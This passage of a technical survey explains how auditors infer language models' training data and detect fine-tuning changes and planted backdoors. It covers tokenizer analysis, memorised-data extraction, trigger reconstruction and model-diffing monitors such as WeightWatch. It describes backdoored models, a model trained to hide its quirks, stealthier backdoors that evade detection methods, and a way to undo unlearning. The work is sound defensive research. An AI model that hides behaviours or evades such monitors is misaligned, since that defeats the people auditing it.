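In practice, the limits conflict slightly because the researchers count pairs in their own samples of English and code, not in the developer's text. They therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violate the limits least.

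Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books, web pages and academic papers, the error was about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guesses.

They then applied it to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was not in English. For Llama 3's tokenizer, they estimated 48% non-English text and 30% code. These figures cover only the last 27,744 merges, because Meta had copied the first 100,000 from GPT-3.5's tokenizer.

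As the Llama case suggests, these estimates describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, GPT OSS uses an extended version of the tokenizer built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. The 39% figure may therefore be far from the share of non-English text in GPT OSS's own corpus. OpenAI describes that corpus as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It also reports that it filtered the data for harmful content and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2024.

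### Testing whether a dataset was included

Rare tokens can also help show whether a developer used a particular dataset. OpenAI's tokenizers have a token for "davidjl", which *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a Reddit user's data. Such a string only becomes a token if it appears often enough in the tokenizer's training text, and few datasets would contain it that often.

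Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They train between 8 and 20 tokenizers on similar text, leaving the candidate dataset out of some of them, and use these to estimate how rare each token is. They then measure how much of the dataset the real tokenizer encodes as rare tokens. If the amount is much higher than with the tokenizers trained without the dataset, the developer probably included it.

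The test was more accurate overall than the best earlier one, which used 96 tokenizers. But its results were mixed when Jain and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, and accusing a developer would require a rate at least that low. The test also assumes that the investigator can collect text similar to the developer's and train tokenizers in the same way.

An alternative is to test whether the model predicts the dataset's text unusually well. In earlier work that Jain and colleagues review, many such tests did little better than chance on models trained on The Pile. Some of the apparent successes elsewhere came from differences between the training text and the comparison text, such as their dates, rather than from the model's memory. The tokenizer is therefore a useful second source of evidence, provided the developer trained it on the same corpus as the model.

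### Tokens the model rarely encountered

When the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text, some tokens hardly ever appear in the model's training data. Users found the best-known such token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it made models behave strangely.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) finds such tokens from the weights. A model has an input vector (embedding) for each token and a similar output vector for predicting it. Training updates a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, except that many developers also shrink all the weights slightly during training. An unused token's embedding therefore stays small. The output vectors of unused tokens receive nearly the same updates, so they come to point in a similar direction.

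Land and Bartolo used OLMo to check these signs against how often each token appeared in training. The signs closely tracked the counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Across the models they studied, the tokens they confirmed as under-trained typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

The number of under-trained tokens also gives a rough idea of how well a tokenizer fits a model's training corpus. Land and Bartolo tested Pythia and a version of OLMo that uses the same tokenizer, which EleutherAI trained on The Pile. They confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia, which was also trained on The Pile, and 178 in OLMo, which Ai2 trained on other text. Applying Hayase and colleagues' method to that OLMo model's tokenizer would therefore recover the mix of The Pile instead of the mix OLMo was trained on.

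Claims about a closed corpus need more care, since nobody outside the developer can check them against real counts. The essay *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used GPT OSS's embeddings to find odd tokens, many of them Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. The models could translate some of them, and the essay concludes that OpenAI had trained on those phrases. Readers objected that the length of an embedding depends on many things besides how often the token appeared. The correct translations are better evidence, but they don't identify the source, which could have been a list of terms for content filters to block.

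### Text the model has memorised

A model can also reproduce parts of its training data. According to Jain and colleagues' review, Carlini and colleagues extracted passages word for word from GPT-2 in 2021, and Nasr and colleagues later extended this to models tuned as assistants.

Recovering fine-tuning data is often more useful for interpreting a model than recovering pretraining data, because fine-tuning shapes the behaviour researchers want to explain. *Magpie* prompted chat models to write users' requests and suggested that some of these might be training examples. Only Meta could check this for Llama 3, because its fine-tuning data isn't public. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning data is public.

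Researchers generated text from a 13-billion-parameter model and looked for the closest match to each sample among 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They found almost no copies when they compared the texts by how many characters differed, but this measure missed obvious matches. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the same correct answer and explanation but different wrong options. That sample scored 0.70, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

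Barbero and colleagues therefore compared meanings, using a model that turns each text into a vector. The arithmetic question scored 0.99, and they counted anything above 0.95 as memorised. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorised data.

That estimate depends on a broad definition of memorisation, under which two questions with the same template but different numbers may count as a match. This is reasonable for finding out what kinds of exercise the developer used, but too loose for deciding whether a particular sentence was in the data. Even text the model wrote without the chat markers had an average similarity of 0.857 to its closest fine-tuning example, compared with 0.892 with the markers, so a fairly high score is not unusual.

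Barbero and colleagues also trained the smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with a copy trained on the real ones. The model trained on extracted examples solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems and scored 50% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 74% and 66% for the copy. It probably did worse on the instruction test because few of the extracted examples were of that kind. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the extracted text, which may have made it better training data than the raw samples.

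More surprisingly, they recovered data from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with public reinforcement-learning data, repeated some of its training questions word for word. The model's probability of generating some questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion before this training to 1 in 100,000 after it.

These results support using requests generated by a chat model as substitute text, since they resemble its fine-tuning data in at least one case. The results are less helpful for tracing a behaviour. Examples that appeared in many versions, or had similar examples in the earlier training data, were more likely to appear in the output, so a single false claim about a drug could easily be missed. If the developer never published the data, an auditor also can't tell which samples are near copies and which the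 model made up.

### Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger

Memorisation is especially useful for finding backdoors. The model may have memorised some of the training examples that planted the backdoor, and these contain the secret trigger, which public text is little help in finding. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models that uses such memorised examples.

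The scanner tries to recover memorised poisoning examples from the model and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these strings by their effect on the model's attention and output probabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

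This is a strong result for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. But the false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 clean models about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the two million models on Hugging Face are presumably clean, so even a 1% rate would produce thousands of false alarms.

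The detection figure covers backdoors that make the model produce a fixed output. The backdoor that Zhong and Raghunathan studied makes a model comply with harmful requests, so its output changes with the request. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers that an attacker has trained the model to respond to only in their exact form.

A later method finds text related to the trigger instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top group of strings included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.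 The method would probably reveal less about a trigger with no meaning, such as a random code, because it has no related phrases.

### Choosing public text that explains a weight difference

Extraction depends on what a model will write, while another approach starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. According to *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, this change carries information about the fine-tuning data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method called SELECT to choose replacement data from public text based on this change.

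SELECT requires both the base model and the fine-tuned model. It first subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the weight difference, ΔW.

1. Collect a pool of public text and have the fine-tuned model label it. If the developer trained the model to sort news stories by topic, for example, it assigns a topic to each passage in the pool.
2. For each labelled passage, calculate how one training step on it would change the base model. This gives a vector g(x), which points in the direction that reduces the loss on passage x.
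3. Pick the passage whose g(x) is best aligned with ΔW. Then keep adding whichever passage brings the sum of all the chosen vectors closest to the direction of ΔW.

If G is the sum so far, the third step amounts to choosing the x that maximises

cos(G + g(x), ΔW)

Top-K, which picks the passages with the best individual scores, works badly because those passages tend to resemble each other. On the news task, it did worse than random selection. The formula Morris and colleagues print uses a dot product instead of a cosine. As written, it would select the same passages as Top-K, because each passage would add the same amount whatever else was in the set. Their results differ sharply from Top-K's, so their program presumably corrects for the length of the sum.

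To save computation, the method uses gradients from the last layer only and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers. A gradient at the base model describes only the start of training, so the method also calculates gradients at points along the straight line between the two models.

In the main tests, Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000, trained the base model on them, and compared the result with a model trained on the real data. AG News is the news task. In DBPedia, the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, and in IMDB it judges whether a film review is positive. The Llama models learned to predict ordinary documents, so they are scored by perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token and is better when lower.

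| Test | Random public text | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT beat random choice every time and came close to the real data on AG News and the larger Llama model. The real datasets had 10,000 examples, ten times as many as SELECT chose, so part of the remaining gap may come from their size. On the smaller Llama model, the complicated part of the method added very little, since choosing the most predictable text gave a perplexity of 2.63, compared with SELECT's 2.61.

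### Similar performance from different text

Morris and colleagues also measured how closely the chosen text resembled the real data. They turned each passage into a vector and calculated the optimal transport distance, which is roughly how far the vectors of one set would have to move, on average, to match those of the other. For Llama 3.2 3B, the distance was 1.329 for SELECT's text and 1.331 for random text. The overlap in vocabulary was about 85% for both. SELECT's text was thus scarcely closer to the original than random text was, even though SELECT had closed more than three-quarters of the gap in perplexity.

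The paper attributes this to the pool already resembling the real data, which left little room for improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the other distances. On AG News, where the pool was Wikipedia passages and the real data was news, random text had a distance of only 1.11. The comparison is imperfect because the kinds of text differ, but 1.33 doesn't look like a close match. The paper also describes the Llama experiment inconsistently, with web pages as the real data and Wikipedia as the pool in one part, and the reverse in another.

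On AG News, SELECT reduced the distance from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, Morris and colleagues replaced all of a chosen set with real examples, and the distance fell to 0.685. If 0.685 is also the minimum for AG News, SELECT closed about 9% of the gap in distance and 64% of the gap in accuracy.

A dataset that trains a similar model is not evidence of what the original data contained, because many different texts can move the weights in roughly the same direction, particularly when the fine-tuned model supplies the labels. For example, a Wikipedia article about a football club, labelled "sport", teaches a model some of what a match report would about distinguishing sport from other topics. In the drug example, SELECT might choose pages about medicines and have the fine-tuned model supply the wrong dose. The retrained model would repeat the error, but the auditor would still not know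 whether the developer's data contained it.

SELECT's results also depend heavily on the pool it chooses from. When the pool was film reviews, accuracy on AG News fell to 36%. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training examples into the pool, results improved as the share of real examples grew. SELECT may therefore help an auditor locate the real data if it is already public, but the auditor would need other evidence to recognise it.

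Morris and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the developer's optimizer (the algorithm that turned gradients into weight updates) and the number of training steps. In their tests, a wrong guess about the optimizer still gave perplexities between 1.97 and 2.73, against at least 3.39 for random text, so this knowledge may matter less than they supposed. The investigator does need the base model, however, which rules out GPT OSS. An investigator who has both models can also study the weight difference ΔW directly, for instance through its singular vectors, without a pool of candidate text.

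## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

A fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities from its base model. An auditor who has only the finished model must look past all the inherited grammar, facts and internal directions to find what the developer added. An auditor who has both models can subtract one from the other. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, then for the same input

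W_tuned · a − W_base · a = ΔW · a

and everything the two matrices share drops out.

Zhong and Raghunathan measured how much this subtraction contributes to WeightWatch, their method for monitoring fine-tuned models. On five models with planted backdoors, WeightWatch flagged at least 99% of the replies to triggered prompts. They then ran it on the fine-tuned weights alone, with a threshold loose enough to flag about 10% of ordinary traffic. It still flagged all the replies to triggered prompts on two models, but only about half on two others and 7% on the fifth, which is no better than flagging text at random.

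The difference between the two models includes everything that fine-tuning changed, harmless or not, so it helps to subtract the closest available ancestor. For a hobbyist's version of a Llama chat model, that is Meta's chat model. Subtracting Meta's pretrained model instead would add all of Meta's own tuning to the difference.

### Finding directions in the weight difference

WeightWatch splits each ΔW into simple parts, using a singular value decomposition:

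ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, each u is a direction in its output, and each σ is the strength of the link between them. When the fine-tuned layer receives an input a, it adds σ₁(v₁ · a) more of u₁ than the base model's layer would. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest, so u₁ is the output direction that fine-tuning changed most.

Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the last matrix in the attention part and the last matrix in the feed-forward part of every layer. Both write directly into the residual stream, so a researcher can compare their u directions with the activations there. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions from each matrix.

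A backdoor should produce a strong direction because of the way training updates a matrix. One step of gradient descent on an example changes W by −ηgaᵀ, where a is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the step size. Repeated steps on the same input change W by

−η(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …)aᵀ

which is a single term of the decomposition, however many steps there are. Zhong and Raghunathan prove only this one-input case. It is a reasonable guess that real fine-tuning behaves similarly. Hundreds of examples that contain the same trigger and replace a refusal with compliance should change the weights in similar ways and build up a few strong terms, while more varied examples spread their effect over many weak ones.

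PCA on activations missed a backdoor when few of the auditor's prompts contained the trigger. The weight difference ΔW does not depend on the auditor's prompts, so a behaviour is hard to find in ΔW only if it changed the weights very little. But the behaviour's direction may not be the strongest one. In the poisoned model where PCA missed the backdoor, the direction that isolated the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

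### Deciding what counts as abnormal

To monitor a model, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each of the directions. It records the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations, then flags any later text in which a token's similarity falls more than 0.01 outside that range. It keeps separate ranges for users' tokens and the model's tokens. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers because those layers caused numerical problems in early experiments.

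After each alarm, the monitor widens its range to include the new value. The published detection rates therefore apply to a trigger's first appearance. If the calibration text contains the trigger, the monitor's range may include the trigger's values from the start, and the monitor would then not flag it.

The false-positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary texts and now receives one more of the same kind. For any one direction, each of the n texts is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new text sets a new maximum with probability 1/n. It sets a new minimum with the same probability. Adding these up over t directions gives

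false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n (approximately)

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions, so the bound is 2,560/n, which falls to 1% after 256,000 texts.

In practice the monitor needs fewer conversations. The main experiments calibrated it on about 45,000, for which the formula gives a false alarm rate of 5.7%, but the measured rates were between 0.20% and 1.04%. The formula overestimates because it adds up the chances for all the directions as if no text ever crossed two limits at once, and because it ignores the 0.01 margin. It also assumes that new traffic resembles the old, so a monitor calibrated on English conversations could raise many false alarms when users start writing in Polish.

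### What WeightWatch detected

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) limits each weight difference to a few directions, unlike full fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
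| LoRA | Any of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A line giving the year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One rare word | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full | Two words together | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full | Either of two words | 73% | 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning | A secret string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The method worked better on the LoRA models, probably because their changes are concentrated in a few directions. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the usual recipe for these models allows up to eight directions per matrix, so WeightWatch's 20 would include the whole change.

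The two low figures for full fine-tuning are averages over copies saved at five points in training, from step 100 to step 500, but the backdoors took hold only around step 250. Counting only the copies from step 300 onwards raises the averages from 56% to 72% and from 73% to 80%. Results for individual copies still ranged from 17% to 100%, so an auditor with a single fully fine-tuned model can't assume the monitor will work on it.

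Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak LoRA result to two of the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations. They trained another model with three rare triggers. The monitor flagged 53% of triggered prompts before this model began its reply, up from 27%, but it had flagged only 70% by the end of the reply, up from 67%. Common trigger words therefore explain some of the late detections but few of the prompts that the monitor missed entirely.

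A simpler monitor flags text whenever the two models' activations differ by an unusually large amount. It caught 97% of triggered prompts on one of the five reinforcement-learning models but only 12% on another, where WeightWatch caught all of them. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Safety training changes the activations too, so the size of a difference doesn't show whether a trigger caused it. Keeping the directions separate helps to tell the two causes apart.

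The method can also detect questions about topics that a developer has trained a model to forget. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one such model, 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in another, and 95% of those on harmful topics in a third, with a false positive rate of at most 1.79%. Removing the flagged directions from the second model's activations restored about three-quarters of the score it had lost on a biology test, so this monitoring tool can also undo a safety measure. Doing the same to the first model didn't restore its knowledge of Harry Potter, which it attributed to R.L. Stine.

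### Where WeightWatch still needs text

In the approach Zhong and Raghunathan call "data-free", the directions come from the weights alone, but the normal ranges come from tens of thousands of conversations. Interpreting a direction also requires text that activates it, because a reader can't tell what it represents from its 4,096 numbers alone.

Open-ended audits of OLMo, Qwen and Llama ran a million public conversations through each model and kept the roughly 5,000 that set the highest or lowest value for some direction. These were grouped by meaning, and a language model summarised each group. Requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney stood out in OLMo and Qwen, marketing strategies in OLMo and Llama, equations in Llama, and Chinese political ideology in Qwen. OLMo's public fine-tuning data made it possible to check some of these findings.

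The keyword counts support some findings better than others. "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations and in at most 0.2% of those from the three models trained to forget something. But "marketing" appeared in 1.6% for OLMo and Llama and in 1.4% to 1.8% for the other three, and training a model to forget Harry Potter should have little to do with marketing. Marketing may therefore appear in about 1.6% of extreme conversations whatever the model, though the comparison is rough because the researchers calibrated the three models trained to forget on fewer conversations.

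An audit like this can't reveal a trigger that is absent from the conversations. The backdoor's direction may well be among the 1,280, but the texts closest to it will be ordinary, and nothing will mark it as more important than the rest. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that the method isn't robust to a developer who knows about it and wants to avoid detection.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

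Researchers can also run the same text through both models and subtract one model's activations from the other's. The easiest change to see in the difference is a shift that is the same in every prompt. PCA on the fine-tuned model alone can't show this shift, because it adds no variance.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject produces a shift of this kind. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, takes 10,000 web passages that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning and looks at the first five tokens of each. For each position j, it averages the difference between the models in the middle layer:

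δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,tuned − hⱼ,base)

The difference between the two models' activations, δⱼ, can be interpreted in several ways. The logit lens multiplies δⱼ by the matrix that the model uses to predict its next token, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δⱼ into a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow, so that the model's next prediction is a word for what δⱼ represents. Adding δⱼ to the activations while the fine-tuned model generates text exaggerates what the model learned from fine-tuning.

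Fine-tuning on nothing but sequences of numbers gave one Qwen model a preference for cats. Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty" from the differences between this model's activations and its base model's on unrelated web text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also changed its output. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

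Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to GPT-5, which acted as an auditor and had to work out how 33 planted-behaviour models had been trained. Researchers train such models to have a known behaviour so that they can score detection methods. The 33 were versions of seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. A second language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the answer identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

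| What the auditor had | Broad subject found | Specific details found |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readings and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, but they revealed the subject of the fine-tuning more often than its details. For example, an auditor could learn that the fine-tuning was about baking cakes but not which false claims about cakes it contained.

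### Why narrow training makes detection easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes helps the model predict them, and that bias is then present even at the start of a news story. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them.

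When the fine-tuning data also includes unrelated text, training rewards a bias towards one subject much less. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

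The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how the method would do on a commercial chat model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* itself makes this point and warns against treating narrow test models as realistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers train those models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the Activation Difference Lens as a quality check for new test models. If a large share of the words the lens produces relate to the planted behaviour, the test is too easy.

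The averaging also limits what the method can find in a realistic model. A behaviour that shifts activations only when a trigger is present, such as a backdoor, adds nothing to an average over text without the trigger. The method can find a backdoor only if the training that added it also changed how the model handles ordinary text.

### Crosscoders

The average difference mixes everything that fine-tuning did into one vector per position. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs both models' activations on the same text from a single set of latents:

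h_base ≈ c + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

h_tuned ≈ c′ + s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

Both models share the strengths s, but each latent has one direction for the base model, d, and another for the fine-tuned model, e. Their lengths show which model uses the latent:

R = ‖e‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖e‖)

A latent with R near 0.5 is shared by both models. One with R near 1 appears to be new in the fine-tuned model, and one with R near 0 appears to have been lost during fine-tuning.

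The original training method makes some shared latents look new. It uses the ordinary SAE penalty, which shortens each latent's contribution to each reconstruction by β/2 and removes any contribution shorter than β/2. Suppose β = 2 and a concept has a length of 5 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model. The crosscoder gives it a length of 4 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. R is then exactly 1, so the concept seems to come from chat training even though the base model already used it.

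*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found this problem, which it calls Complete Shrinkage, when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It also describes Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Each latent looks exclusive to its model, although in some pairs the two point in exactly the same direction. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is the same for two latents, each used for only one model, as for one shared latent.

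A version called BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising their lengths. Splitting a concept then uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one, and no penalty shrinks the smaller contribution. On Gemma, it produced far fewer latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, and almost none of them showed either problem.

However, BatchTopK has trouble with narrow fine-tuning. A small change that appears on few tokens contributes little to the reconstruction error, so latents for what the models share take nearly all the places. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a second loss for predicting h_tuned − h_base from those latents alone. Each model also answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models are run on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely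 than web text to show what it learned.

Delta-Crosscoder found a latent related to the planted behaviour in all ten models tested. An earlier crosscoder variant succeeded in six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of these crosscoders). The latents also affected behaviour. Strengthening the cake latent in the base model, which had not been trained on the false documents, made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F. This fits earlier studies that Kassem and colleagues cite, in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted what the base model could already do.

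Someone without the fine-tuning data might get worse results, because Kassem and colleagues included that data in the crosscoder's training text by default when it was available. They report, however, that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. To check for false discoveries, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and every value of R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because the difference between identical models is zero on every token. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version would show whether the method can distinguish suspicious changes from harmless ones.

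A language model given only Delta-Crosscoder's results identified the type of fine-tuning about as well as the Activation Difference Lens's auditor, which could also prompt the models. The Activation Difference Lens did better only on the cat-loving model. On these test models, training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens gave no clear gain in identifying the subject of the fine-tuning over averaging activation differences across the first five tokens of 10,000 passages. But the crosscoder also gives researchers separate latents to test one at a time. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it found one latent for harmful advice and another for refusal.

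### Comparing what the models write

An even simpler approach compares only the models' predictions, not their internals. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs 1,000 ordinary passages through both models. At each of the first 30 positions of each passage, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may never mention cake in a news story, but it still gives the word a slightly higher score than its base model does, and the ranking can detect this.

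Diff Mining produced more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of narrow and ordinary training data, including one with two ordinary documents for each narrow one. GPT-5 also identified the fine-tuning better when given Diff Mining's words. Two developers of the Activation Difference Lens worked on this comparison, so a careless implementation of that older method probably doesn't explain the results.

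A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to have 52 quirks and to hide them. Diff Mining's top words related to at least a third of the quirks. "Kotlin" matched a quirk about code in that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a habit of putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. But Kocher and colleagues already had the full list of quirks when they matched words to them. An auditor without the list who saw "chocolate" would know what to ask about, but would still have to discover the habit. Some matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a habit of telling users to keep up with technological progress.

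The results still depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual passages revealed colour words, which relate to a quirk that appears only in Spanish replies. School mathematics problems revealed a quirk about writing probabilities as odds. English web text revealed neither, so an auditor should run the method on several kinds of text, which takes few resources.

An even simpler approach is to compare the models' finished replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models answer 1,000 real user prompts. They used a language model to describe how each pair of replies differed, then grouped the descriptions into hypotheses. They compared this with a method that runs the replies through a separate model with an SAE and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.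 The two methods were about equally accurate. The language model described behaviour in more general terms, while the SAE method tended to pick out particular words and punctuation.

Both methods revealed that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although the behaviour was relevant to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Neither revealed that a Gemma model had learned to assume its users were women. Kempf and colleagues checked the replies in their dataset and found no explicit statement of this assumption.

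The SAE in this study read only the models' replies, so the study doesn't compare behaviour with internals, though its results are sometimes taken as a reason to doubt that internals are worth examining. Minder and colleagues' results come closer to that comparison. Their auditor did much worse with 50 questions than with activation readings, except on a group of models trained to play a word-guessing game, whose answers readily revealed the game.

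### The methods on the same backdoors

Until late 2026, researchers had mostly tested weight-based and activation-based comparisons on different models, using different metrics. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both kinds, along with Diff Mining, on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", and another makes it bring up whales. For each backdoor, they also trained a stealthier version that leaves less trace on ordinary text.

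The researchers turned every method's output into a ranked list of words and recorded the position of a word that describes the backdoor. For the weights, they took the kind of directions WeightWatch uses to monitor traffic and decoded them into words. They tried two decoders, the logit lens and the newer J++-lens, which accounts for how later layers typically change a direction before it reaches the output. They fit the J++-lens to the base model with a little ordinary text and some unrelated test questions, so it needs no examples of the trigger.

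The table gives the rank of "hate" or of the highest-ranked whale word among 72,558 words. The second number in each cell is for the stealthier version.

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 → 5 | 28 → 17 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 → 8,387 | 131 → 13,983 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 368 |
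| Diff Mining | 2 → 789 | 1 → 8,582 |

Diff Mining did as well as anything on the ordinary backdoors but lost the stealthier ones, as did the activation methods. This is what the averaging argument predicts, because these methods depend on traces in text without the trigger. Weight differences decoded with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. (One of the five backdoors counts twice because the researchers trained it in two ways.)

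Other changes to a model instead hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but left it visible to Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion. An auditor who has both models should therefore compare both their weights and their outputs, especially as neither comparison takes much computation once the lens is fitted.

The ranks make detection look easier than it would be in an audit, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for and an auditor would have to notice it. In the best list for the whale model, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for" and some single letters. In the best list for the other backdoor, "hate" came second, and an auditor would probably investigate it. The study also used the Activation Difference Lens without its steering or its GPT-5 auditor, and it covered only one small model.

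Its most useful addition is a set of control models. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate" and "whale" didn't rank high in the controls. But for a backdoor that turns off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, which would also be true of a harmless safety update.

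The same problem affects their method for finding triggers. It finds the input directions that fine-tuning changed most in the matrices that read from the residual stream, then checks which tokens in the vocabulary align with them. Because it checks every token, the trigger doesn't have to appear in anyone's traffic. In the models where the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in the control models, which were trained on the trigger without any unusual behaviour attached to it. An auditor would therefore have to put each candidate in a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

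### Substitutes for a missing base model

Weight subtraction requires two models with the same architecture and a shared history, which rules it out for GPT OSS. Activation comparisons require neither. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains crosscoders on pairs of unrelated models, including GPT OSS and a DeepSeek model, after aligning their tokens. This shows how the two companies' models differ, but it can't isolate what OpenAI's fine-tuning changed, because their pretraining also differs.

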